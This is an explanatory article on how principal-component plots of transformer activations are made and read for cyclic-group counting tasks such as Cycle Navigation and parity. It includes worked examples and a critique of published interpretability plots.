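# Principal-component plots of transformer activations on cyclic-group counting tasks

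## Counting around a cycle, and what a transformer stores while doing it

A principal-component plot is a scatter plot of data with too many dimensions to draw. It shows only the two directions along which the data vary most. Researchers plot a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between its input and output, hoping to see how the network works. Small arithmetic tasks suit the method because the experimenter knows every correct answer and can colour each dot by it. One such task is counting around a cycle, as a clock does with hours. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind drew these plots for a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) that had learned to follow moves around a ring of five places, and they concluded that it counts its input tokens.

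### The ring of five

Suppose five places in a ring are numbered 0 to 4, so that one step forward from 4 leads to 0. Adding 3 to 4 on this ring means starting at 4 and taking three steps forward, through 0 and 1 to 2. So 4 + 3 = 2 here, and 2 is also the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The numbers 0 to 4 with this addition form the cyclic group of order 5. More generally, the cyclic group of order n consists of the remainders 0 to n − 1, and the sum of two elements is the remainder of their ordinary sum after division by n. Mathematicians call this addition modulo n, or "mod n". The word "group" implies, among other things, that every move has an inverse. On the ring of five, three steps forward undo two steps forward, since five steps lead all the way round. The word "cyclic" means that a single element, here 1, produces all the others when added to itself repeatedly.

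The task that the DeepMind researchers built on this ring is called Cycle Navigation. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, define it, the input is a string of tokens, each of them a move: 0 for stay, 1 for increase, 2 for decrease. The walk always starts at place 0, and the correct output is the place where it ends. Their worked example is the string 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1. The walker stays at 0, steps to 1, stays there, steps back to 0, and then goes forward to 1 and to 2. The answer is 2. (The labels are a small trap. As a token, "2" means one step back. As an answer, it is a place on the ring.)

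Counting the moves gives this answer more quickly. The string has two stays, three increases and one decrease. Each stay adds 0, each increase adds 1 and each decrease subtracts 1, so the walk ends at 3 − 1 = 2. For any string with u increases and d decreases, the answer is (u − d) mod 5. A negative difference wraps around, so a single decrease ends at −1 mod 5, which is 4.

The formula does not depend on the order of the moves. Delétang and colleagues also list the string 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, a rearrangement of the six tokens above, with the answer 2. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, call a model order-blind if its output depends only on how often each token occurs. An order-blind model loses no information on a ring, but it must lose information for many other groups, since turning a cube about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the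 same turns in the opposite order.

A finite-state machine can also solve the task with very little memory. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and the current state and the incoming token together determine the next state. Five states are enough here. In state q, the token 0 leaves the machine in q, the token 1 sends it to (q + 1) mod 5, and the token 2 sends it to (q − 1) mod 5. The state after the last token is the answer, and the memory required does not grow with the length of the string.

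### What "counting" can mean

The quick method and the five-state machine agree on every string, yet they keep track of different things. To say that a network counts is therefore ambiguous. It might hold the whole count triple (s, u, d), where s is the number of stays. It might hold only the difference u − d. Or it might hold only the remainder of that difference modulo 5, as the machine does. Four strings of six moves show how these come apart:

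| Input | Count triple (s, u, d) | Difference u − d | Remainder mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 2 1 1 | (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 2 2 0 0 0 | (3, 0, 3) | −3 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | (0, 6, 0) | 6 | 1 |

The triple determines the difference, and the difference determines the remainder, but not the other way around. The three also carry quite different amounts of information. Strings of length L have (L + 1)(L + 2)/2 possible triples and 2L + 1 possible differences, but never more than five remainders. For six moves, there are 28 triples and 13 differences; for forty, there are 861 and 81.

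A system that updates a remainder only handles the same set of remainders, however long the input, whereas one that counts first and then converts the count into a remainder keeps encountering counts it has not seen before. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, looked for this weakness on the ring of two, where the task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s (its parity). They trained transformers on strings of 40 tokens in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, so the number of 1s was usually near 20. They then varied the probability of a 1 from 0.05 to 0.95. Accuracy dropped sharply as the probability moved away from one half, and it dropped for strings with unusual numbers of 1s. An LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, made no errors at any setting. Liu and colleagues took this as consistent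 with the hypothesis that their transformers count the 1s and only then reduce modulo 2. That seems the natural reading, though it infers an internal quantity from a pattern of mistakes.

Other failures are harder to interpret. *Rational Transductors* (2026) tested a two-layer transformer on counting 1s modulo 5. It partly succeeded on strings of the training length, 50, but fell to 20 percent, the chance level, on longer ones. The same weakness could be responsible, but this transformer also used learned codes for the positions in the string. Training on 50 positions presumably left the later codes meaningless, which would be enough to make it fail whatever it was counting.

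Holding only a remainder does not require a table of five discrete states either. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) sketches a model for the ring of three whose entire memory is one complex number. The number starts at 1, and each input x rotates it by x times 120 degrees, so it is always at one of three points on a circle. Its position gives the running sum modulo 3 but not how many full turns it has made.

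A network that stores the triple and a network that stores only the remainder can both score 100 percent on strings like those in training. As Zhang and Li put it, "Accuracy alone does not reveal what a model has learned", so researchers also examine its activations.

### A transformer layer in steps

A transformer processes all positions of its input at the same time. As Liu and colleagues point out, it could in principle imitate the five-state machine by using one layer for each move, but practical transformers have far fewer layers than there are moves. They therefore have to compute the answer another way, and the parts of a layer determine which ways are possible.

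The network first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table, so the same token always gets the same vector. Many transformers then add a second vector that depends on the token's position, because otherwise the network could not distinguish different orders of the same tokens. In the Cycle Navigation network, each vector has 64 entries.

Next comes attention, the only step in which information moves between positions. From the vector at position i the layer computes three further vectors, using learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at i with the key at j is a score for how strongly position i should draw on position j. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output of attention at position i is the weighted average of the values:

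$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here m is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing the scores by its square root keeps them at a moderate size. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the input has three positions and the scaled scores are 0, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are a quarter, a quarter and a half. If all the scores are equal, the output is a plain average of the values. Most transformers run several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and use one more matrix to merge the results.

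The layer adds this result to the old vector, an arrangement called a residual connection, so information held at a position before attention can still be there afterwards.

After that, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to the existing vector. This step can compute complicated functions of what attention has already collected, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. Layers usually also normalise the vectors by rescaling them.

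For parity, Liu and colleagues prove that one such layer can be enough. Attention adds up the tokens, and the feed-forward part then reduces the sum modulo 2. They also give a construction that works for any finite-state machine, in which each layer joins neighbouring blocks of moves in pairs, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. Forty moves would take six layers. On the ring of five, each block can be summarized by its remainder, so a fairly shallow transformer could do the task without ever holding a full count. The architecture alone doesn't determine whether a trained network computes a full count first or works with remainders throughout.

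### Activations and the readout position

An activation is the vector that the network holds at one token position after a given layer. In Cycle Navigation, an empty token follows the moves, so a string of six moves occupies seven positions. A network with five layers therefore produces 35 activations for that string.

People usually plot the activation at the empty token, called the readout position, because the network gives its answer there. After the last layer, a linear readout multiplies the vector at that position by a learned matrix and adds a constant to each entry. This yields five scores, one for each place on the ring, and the highest score is the network's answer. The empty token is also useful because it carries no move of its own. Before the first layer, its vector is the same for all strings of a given length, so any later difference between those strings at this position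 must have come in through attention. Plotting only this position also gives exactly one dot per input, whether the input has six moves or forty.

Plotting only the readout position can miss information in the early layers. After the first layer, for example, the network may have computed something useful at another position that a later attention step will bring to the readout position. This isn't a problem after the last layer, because the readout uses only the vector at its own position, so everything the answer depends on must be there.

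### Linear separability

The usual standard for judging whether the five colours of dots in such a plot are apart is linear separability, which is a strict one. Two classes of points in the plane are linearly separable if some straight line has all the points of one class on one side and all those of the other class on the other side. In three dimensions a plane replaces the line, and the idea carries over to 64 dimensions. For more than two classes, a linear classifier gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The classes are linearly separable if one choice of weights and constants makes the correct class score highest at every point.

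The parity of two tokens is the smallest case where this fails. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and draw the four possible inputs as the corners of a square. The even inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), lie on one diagonal, and the odd inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on the other. No line separates the two classes. If one did, some expression ax + by + c would be positive at both odd corners and negative at both even corners. But its values at each pair of corners add up to a + b + 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative. A line can separate the input where both tokens are 1 from the other three, for example x + y = 1.5.

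The feed-forward part of a layer can repair the failure by computing a third coordinate, z = max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Then x + y − 2z equals 0 for both even inputs and 1 for both odd ones, so a plane in three dimensions separates them. This step adds no information about the inputs, but it lets a linear readout recover their parity.

A transformer's final readout is a linear classifier. If the network answers every string in some set correctly, the answer classes in that set must therefore be linearly separable at the readout position after the last layer, whatever algorithm the network uses. This isn't guaranteed after earlier layers, so whether the classes are already separable there depends on the particular network.

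## How a principal-component plot is made, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot 64-dimensional activations in two dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components keeps at least as much of the total variance as any other projection onto a plane. PCA does not take into account the correct answers or what later layers do with the activations.

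### From activations to dots

The experimenter first fixes a layer and a position, for instance the readout position after layer 1. She then runs m inputs through the network and stacks their activations in a matrix with one row per input and d columns, where d is 64 for Cycle Navigation. Call row i $x_i$. Next she subtracts the average activation from every row, which centres the cloud of points on zero, and forms the covariance matrix C:

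$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}$$

C has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the single coordinates, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together. (Some software divides by m − 1, which affects neither the directions nor the shares of variance.)

For any direction w, a vector of length 1, the variance of the cloud along w is $w^{\top} C w$. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning:

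$$C w_k = \lambda_k w_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$$

They are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along wₖ. Every other direction is a mixture of eigenvectors, and the variance along it is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction can do better than w₁. Among the directions perpendicular to w₁, the same argument picks out w₂. Each input then becomes a dot with two coordinates, and the explained variance of the plot is the share of the eigenvalues that it keeps:

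$$z_i = \big(w_1\cdot(x_i-\bar{x}),\; w_2\cdot(x_i-\bar{x})\big), \qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}$$

The answer classes come in only after this, as colours.

A case small enough to do by hand is the parity of two tokens, x and y. Suppose a network stores three numbers for each of the four inputs, as follows:

| Input | Parity | Activation | Minus the mean | Comp. 1 | Comp. 2 | Comp. 3 |
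|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | even | (0, 0, 0) | (−3, −1, −0.5) | −2.83 | −1.41 | −0.5 |
| 1 0 | odd | (4, 4, 1) | (1, 3, 0.5) | 2.83 | −1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0 1 | odd | (2, −2, 1) | (−1, −3, 0.5) | −2.83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 1 | even | (6, 2, 0) | (3, 1, −0.5) | 2.83 | 1.41 | −0.5 |

The mean is (3, 1, 0.5), and the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 0\\ 3 & 5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

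The covariance matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 8, (1, −1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 2, and (0, 0, 1) with eigenvalue 0.25. The first component follows token x, the second follows token y, and the third follows the parity. A plot of the first two components shows four dots at the corners of a rectangle and captures 10 of the 10.25 units of variance, or 97.6 percent.

The left-right orientation of such a plot is arbitrary, because if w₁ is an eigenvector then so is −w₁. Two runs of the same analysis can therefore give mirror images. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, any rotation of the plot is equally valid.

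PCA doesn't use the answers, so neat groups in a plot of points coloured by answer are more informative than they would be if the method were designed to find them. This holds only if the experimenter chose the layer and position in advance. Someone who plots every layer and position and publishes the tidiest result has used the answers to choose the plot.

### Choices that change the picture

Many analysts first standardise the coordinates, dividing each by its own standard deviation so that it has variance 1. In the parity example, this doubles the third coordinate and divides the other two by about 2.24. The eigenvalues become 1.6, 1 and 0.4, and parity becomes the second component instead of the third. A horizontal line now separates the even dots from the odd ones, even though the network and inputs are the same and the plot holds less of the variance, 87 percent instead of 98. Standardising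 does not always help, because it can magnify a coordinate that carries only noise as much as one that carries the answer.

Dividing all coordinates by one common number doesn't change the shape of a single-layer plot, since it scales every variance by the same factor. It matters when several layers share a projection. *PRISM* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, centres each layer and divides it by a single scale before fitting one PCA to all of them. Otherwise, the layers with the largest activations could dominate the leading components.

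Pooling inputs of different lengths causes a similar problem. Suppose the four parity inputs occur once as they are and once with an extra 0 at the end, which doesn't change the parity, and that the position codes give the longer strings a 6 in a fourth coordinate where the shorter ones have a 0. That coordinate has variance 9, the largest in the data, so the first component of the pooled set is length and the second follows x. The plot then doesn't show token y, so each dot stands for two inputs, one even and one odd.

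Fitting a separate PCA for each length avoids this, but the axes then have no fixed relation from one plot to the next. Five neat clusters at length 10 and five at length 20 could lie along different directions, and a single linear readout might not work for both. A projection common to all lengths tests for shared directions, provided the offsets between lengths don't dominate it.

One can also subtract each length's own mean before fitting the common projection. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) does something close to this for 26,000 activations of a network that predicts decisions in 26 tasks. It fits one PCA with 64 components, which keep 75.9 percent of the variance, and afterwards removes the mean for each task and each of two sets of context examples. Subtracting afterwards works there because 64 components have room for both the offsets between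 means and other variation. A two-dimensional plot doesn't have that room, so the means have to be subtracted before the fit. On the ring of five, this still removes some information about the answer, because a string of one move can end only at 0, 1 or 4, and the mean activation for that length partly reflects this.

The components also depend on the mix of inputs. If only one input in twenty had x = 1, the variance along the x direction in the parity example would fall from 8 to about 1.5, and the first component would mostly follow y instead. Similarly, among random strings of 40 tokens in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, about 96 percent contain between 14 and 26 ones, so the activations for a count of 3 or 37 hardly affect C.

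In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose the mix of inputs for their plots. They trained small transformers to infer a rule of the form ax + by mod 29 from examples and apply it to a new pair (x, y). For the plots, they held the examples fixed and used each of the 841 possible pairs once. They joined the 512 numbers that an attention head produced at x to the 512 it produced at y, which gave a matrix of 841 rows and 1,024 columns. The dots formed a circle made of smaller circles. To make their order visible, they labelled each number with its logarithm, the power to which 27 must be raised to get that number modulo 29. Ordinary labels would have left the dots in the same places, but the sequence around the circle would have looked scrambled.

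The matrix can contain something other than activations, such as linear probes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how the language model Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. It fits PCA to linear probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, and then projects the outputs of attention heads into the resulting space. This is a sensible way to look for a count, but the count labels helped choose the axes, so a smooth progression from 1 to 150 is less surprising than it would be in a plot of raw activations.

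The first component's share of the variance can differ greatly between layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this share across the language model Pythia-160M, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. It was 5 percent at the embedding, 59 percent at layer 2 and 93 percent at layer 4. It was still 64 percent at layer 11, the last, then dropped to 6 percent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the network it stayed between about 4 and 5 percent throughout. A plot made just before the final normalisation would therefore have very little in common with one made just after it.

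Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat such choices as part of the evidence for an interpretation. That seems right, and it is easy to apply to PCA plots. Whoever publishes one can state the layer, scaling, lengths and sampling of inputs, and can check whether the pattern survives a change in each.

### Separation carries over to the full space, overlap does not

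Suppose a straight line separates two colours in a plot. Then there are numbers a₁, a₂ and b for which a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + b is positive at every dot of one class and negative at every dot of the other. Substituting the definition of the coordinates gives

$$a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + b = (a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2)\cdot x + b', \qquad b' = b - (a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2)\cdot \bar{x}$$

The right-hand side is a linear function of the full activation x, and it has the same sign as before at every input. The line in the plot therefore corresponds to a hyperplane in the full 64-dimensional space, and which side an activation falls on depends only on the two plotted directions. With five classes, the five scores of a linear classifier extend to the full space in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on the explained variance, so if the colours separate in a plot that captures only 5 percent of the variance, they also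 separate in the full space.

The reverse argument fails, as the parity example shows. In the plot, the even inputs sit at two opposite corners of the rectangle and the odd inputs at the other two, so no line separates the classes. But the third component, which the plot omits, is −0.5 for both even inputs and 0.5 for both odd ones, so a plane does separate them. Someone who saw only the plot, which captures 97.6 percent of the variance, might well conclude incorrectly that the network has stored the two tokens and not yet combined them. Shrinking the third number in the odd activations from 1 to 0.01 would reduce its share of the variance to less than a thousandth of a percent. The classes would remain separable, and a readout with a weight a hundred times larger on that number would produce exactly the same scores.

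When there are few inputs, separation in two dimensions is more informative than separation in 64. In 64 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any two-colouring of 65 points in general position (no unlucky alignments), so separability there may be due only to the number of dimensions. Twenty points in general position in the plane have 1,048,576 possible two-colourings, and a straight line can separate only 382 of them, so a clean two-dimensional plot is very unlikely to arise by chance.

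How informative a clean plot is depends on the layer. If the network answers every plotted input correctly, the classes must be separable after the last layer, so a clean plot there shows only that they separate along directions of large variance. A messy plot would still be consistent with separable classes. After the first layer, separability isn't guaranteed, so finding it is informative. It means that a linear readout could recover the answer for the plotted inputs. Probes and causal interventions are needed to test whether later layers use that information, and Hu and colleagues list confusing availability with use among the field's recurring mistakes.

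### How much variance such plots hold

If variance were spread evenly over 64 directions, any two of them would account for about 3 percent of it. Published plots of trained networks usually capture much more than that, but still leave out most of the variance.

He and colleagues report the figures for their modular-arithmetic transformers with two layers:

| Activations | First two components | First four components |
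|---|---|---|
| Circular head, layer 1 | about 40% | about 60% |
| Circular head, layer 2 | about 20% | about 40% |
| Whole attention output, layers 1 and 2 | not given | about 50% and 30% |
| Feed-forward output, layers 1 and 2 | not given | about 10% and 12% |

The plot of circles for the second-layer head therefore omits four fifths of the variance. The circles are still real structure, because if the variance were spread evenly over several hundred directions, the plot would capture less than 1 percent of it. Four components capture the least variance in the feed-forward layers (last row), which He and colleagues think do the multiplying and adding. They also say that they found no clear signal in those layers of how the network performs the additions.

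More recent work reports similar shares. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the first component of a language model's layer-1 activations accounts for 27.8 percent of the variance in one condition and 19.6 percent in another, and the first four together account for about 64 and 61 percent. These activations were averaged before PCA, which tends to raise the shares because it removes variation among individual inputs.

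In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, count records scattered through a long text, and recorded the activation at the end of each record. They then averaged the activations for each record position, from first to tenth. Three components held 98.1 percent of the variance of these averages for Qwen and 97.5 percent for Gemma. But when they assigned individual activations to the nearest average, only 46 percent landed in the right class for Qwen and 40 percent for Gemma. The averages can trace a clean curve even when the activations around them overlap heavily, so a caption that reports explained variance should say whether it was computed on averages or on individual activations.

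Some papers instead count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses this count, with a threshold such as 98 percent, as the effective dimension of a network's activations. Another measure is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if a single direction carries all the variance, and d if all d directions carry equal variance. For the parity example it is about 1.5, even though there are three directions and the one with the least variance holds the answer.

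### Large variance is not importance

Variance measures how widely the activations spread along a direction, but the direction's effect on the output also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it, and PCA doesn't use those weights. In the Cycle Navigation network, the answer depends only on the differences between five scores, and the activations after the last layer affect those differences along at most four directions out of 64. The activations can vary by any amount along the other 60 without changing the answer, and PCA doesn't favour the four that affect it.

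GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, is an extreme case. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions carry 90 percent of the variance in its final layer. On a sample passage, removing the variation along those two did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping the top 32 components, which hold 99 percent of the variance, and discarding the rest raised its perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 29.3 is roughly like guessing among 29 equally likely tokens. Quemy also nudged the final activations along various directions by the same distance and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. The eight directions of largest variance changed them by 0.12 nats on average, eight random directions by 0.56, and eight directions chosen for their effect on the output by 6.0.

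The nudges are a slightly unfair test of the high-variance directions, because a step of fixed size is small compared with how far activations normally vary along them. The removal experiment doesn't have this weakness. A more serious limit is that GPT-2 is unusual. In Pythia-70m and in the final layers of three Qwen models, Quemy found the variance spread over many more directions. In those cases, the top components preserved the predictions about as well as directions chosen for their effect on the scores. Quemy concludes from the 70-million-parameter version that Pythia shows no concentration of variance anywhere, but the 93 percent in the middle of Pythia-160M doesn't fit that conclusion.

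Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a preprint from a company that works on compressing models, reports an even larger loss. Keeping only the 8 components that held about 95 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle blocks raised its perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, which is a reasonable first approximation. However, Salfati also finds that sensitivity is about the same in all directions, in which case the product would follow the variance. The formula therefore doesn't explain the loss, although the measurement is still valid.

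*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that in instruction-tuned language models, the direction of the model's prediction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. At the final layer, the angle was between 73 and 82 degrees, depending on the prompts. These angles alone don't show that training has moved the prediction away from the main axes of variance, because two random directions in a space with a thousand dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

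### A sum modulo 2 that the plot misses

Language models predict tens of thousands of possible tokens, so they are a poor guide to a network with five answers. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) describe a controlled experiment that is much closer to the counting task. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and no attention, to compute two values from a list of binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a designated input, and the hard one was the sum of four other inputs modulo 2, which is counting around a ring of two places. The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the network computed both values without error on new data.

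Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the last hidden layer, from which a linear readout obtains both answers, so the two features play the same role there. To measure how strongly the layer represents each feature, they used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and took the share of variance explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one. In the plot of the first two components, the dots form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the values of the sum are mixed together in both. Anyone who judged the network by this plot would conclude that it had learned to copy one input, but it also computes a cyclic sum perfectly.

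The sum appeared along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three and four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth. They also reduced one network's activations to their leading components and ran the readout on the result. With two components the easy answer was still perfect, but the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four. This is one more than the plots suggest, perhaps because the trained readout relies on a further direction that a newly fitted line wouldn't need. The network does use the weakly represented feature. Shifting the activations along its direction flipped the hard answer without changing the easy one, and the shift required was smaller than for the easy feature.

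Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another part comes from the several inequivalent ways to compute a sum modulo 2. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every pattern of that feature's four inputs as part of it. Frequency in the data also matters, since features present in 10 percent of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

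The bias doesn't always hold. With dropout (random silencing of units during training), training with some optimisers produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour is easier to learn. In transformers that classified letter sequences, however, simpler features took up more variance just before the output, as did features that the network had to output earlier.

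The plot has one advantage in Cycle Navigation that it lacked in these experiments, because the network gives only one answer and no easier answer competes with it for variance. But the network may well represent easier quantities while working out the answer, such as the length of the string or the share of each token, and these could fill the first two components just as the copied input did.

### How far the problem extends, and what speaks for looking anyway

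Other methods that treat variance as a sign of importance have the same bias. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about linear regression and representational similarity analysis in a 2025 paper written mainly for neuroscientists. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a system's activations for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second system, and correlates the two sets of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks that did easier tasks.

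The paper adds a thought experiment based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the intermediate result of the ordinary calculation. A machine computing this way could track the walk around the ring of five without error while a plot of its internal states showed only noise. So a computation need not leave any visible trace of the quantities it works with. For a transformer, the example applies only before the last layer, since the final readout is linear and the answer must be unencrypted by then. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that this kind of computation is too slow for most uses, which may be one reason real networks use formats that are easier to read.

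They don't conclude that researchers should stop looking at representations. The easy features that PCA finds do play a causal part in the network's behaviour, and two networks that look alike because of a shared easy feature do share part of their computation. But the analysis can't be assumed to give a complete account, and they warn of a "streetlight effect" in which a field studies whatever gives the strongest signal. Better-chosen interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually pick their targets with PCA or regression.

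Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a more principled defence. They studied two-layer linear networks, which can be analysed exactly, and simulated nonlinear ones. In general, two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. But networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom, and must use representations specific to the task. If training tends to produce robust networks, representations are a better guide to function than the encryption example suggests. One would need to measure how robust a small transformer trained on a ring of five is to such noise.

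Lampinen and colleagues note that ignoring variance altogether would be no improvement, because most directions in their network are irrelevant to its two outputs and would then count as much as the rest. Choosing directions by their effect on the scores is more promising. This is easy after the last layer of a network with five answers, because the readout matrix supplies the four directions that matter. It works less well at earlier layers, as Quemy's results for GPT-2 show. At the final layer, 32 directions chosen from the readout gave a perplexity of 236, against 269 for the top 32 principal components. At layer 6, with 64 directions each, the principal components did much better, 130 against 264. The activations at layer 6 feed into later layers, which amplify directions that the readout would ignore.

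## The Cycle Navigation experiment and its plots

The principal-component plots of Cycle Navigation come from an appendix to a study by Delétang and colleagues. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to find out which kinds of network can learn a rule from short inputs and apply it to much longer ones. They ranked the tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them, and Cycle Navigation is at the lowest level because five states are enough. Their transformer did far better than chance on it but still failed, so they examined its activations to find out why.

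### Training and scores

The transformer has five layers, each with eight attention heads. At each of a million training steps, Delétang and colleagues drew a length between 1 and 40 and generated 128 new strings of moves, for a total of 128 million strings. They then tested the network on lengths 41 to 500 and averaged its accuracy over these lengths to get the score. Random guessing scores 20 percent, and they count a task as solved at 90 percent or more.

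The transformer scored 61.9 percent. The best LSTM and the best plain recurrent network (RNN), a simpler relative of the LSTM, both scored 100 percent. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring tokens, scored at chance level.

The 61.9 percent is the best score among 150 transformers, which covered ten random initialisations (seeds), three learning rates and five options for position codes. The team reported the maximum because, they argue, it better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. That is fair for a question about capability, but a typical run did much worse. The mean over ten seeds was 33.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.5. If the best network is one of those ten, the other nine averaged about 31 percent and none can have scored above about 46. The plots, which presumably show the best network, would then describe an unusually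 successful run.

An average over 460 lengths also does not show how a network fails. A network would score about 61.9 percent if it answered perfectly up to length 281 and guessed after that, or if it was right 61.9 percent of the time at every length.

Delétang and colleagues also tested whether more layers or more training would help. They trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000 to 10 million steps, and all fifteen combinations scored between 22.0 and 25.9 percent on Cycle Navigation. They conclude from the results on all tasks that more data and parameters don't overcome the limitation. The test is weak for this task because every network in it used relative position codes, which depend on the distance between two tokens. Networks with these codes do badly on Cycle Navigation at any size, and the network that scored 61.9 percent almost certainly didn't use them.

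### A network without position codes

The appendix doesn't specify which positional encoding the analysed network uses. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), lists the scores separately for each encoding, and both 61.9 and 33.9 ± 10.5 appear under "None". Since the figures agree to the decimal, these are very likely the same networks.

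Without position codes, the order of the moves doesn't affect the network's activation at the readout position. Two strings with the same count triple produce the same activation there after every layer, so they share one dot in any plot of that position. Such a plot can have at most 45 different dots for strings of 8 moves and 231 for strings of 20.

The lack of position codes also means that the network can't have failed because of unfamiliar codes. Delétang and colleagues suggest that transformers generally do badly on longer inputs because the codes take on values that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues had a similar result on parity. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the network trained on the later codes too, improved accuracy at unseen lengths but didn't make it perfect. Removing the codes gave similar results.

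### Attention in the first layer

The appendix shows the attention weights of all 40 heads for one string of eight moves. The empty token brings the number of positions to nine, so each map is a nine-by-nine grid. Delétang and colleagues describe two patterns in the first layer. At the empty token, heads pick out the tokens 0 and 2, most clearly in the first two heads. The description of the other positions is terse, but it most likely means that the weights there are the same across the whole string. Such uniform attention outputs an average in which each kind of token contributes in proportion to its number. They conclude that the matrix that merges the heads can then compute how often each token occurs.

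The selective heads can't do the counting if they are as selective as the description implies. A head's weights add up to 1, so if it attends only to 0s, three 0s get a third each and six get a sixth each, and in both cases the output is the value vector of the token 0. Delétang and colleagues note that the output is just the value of the attended token, but they don't conclude that such a head can't count. A partly selective head does carry information about the count. If it weights each 0 twice as heavily as any other token, three 0s among nine positions receive half of the total weight, and six receive 80 percent.

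Uniform averages at the other positions don't explain the discrepancy either, because the readout position can collect them only in the second layer, and the plot was made after the first. Either some heads at the empty token spread their weight over several kinds of token, or the plot shows a different position. Neither the text nor the caption specifies the position.

The paper is also inconsistent about the tokens. It defines 0 as stay, 1 as increase and 2 as decrease, so the answer depends on the numbers of 1s and 2s. But its analysis describes the task as counting the 0s and 1s and subtracting modulo 5, while the heads pick out 0 and 2. For the string 0 1 0 2 1 1, the correct answer is 3 − 1 = 2, but subtracting the number of 1s from the number of 0s gives 2 − 3 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5, and subtracting the other way round gives 1.

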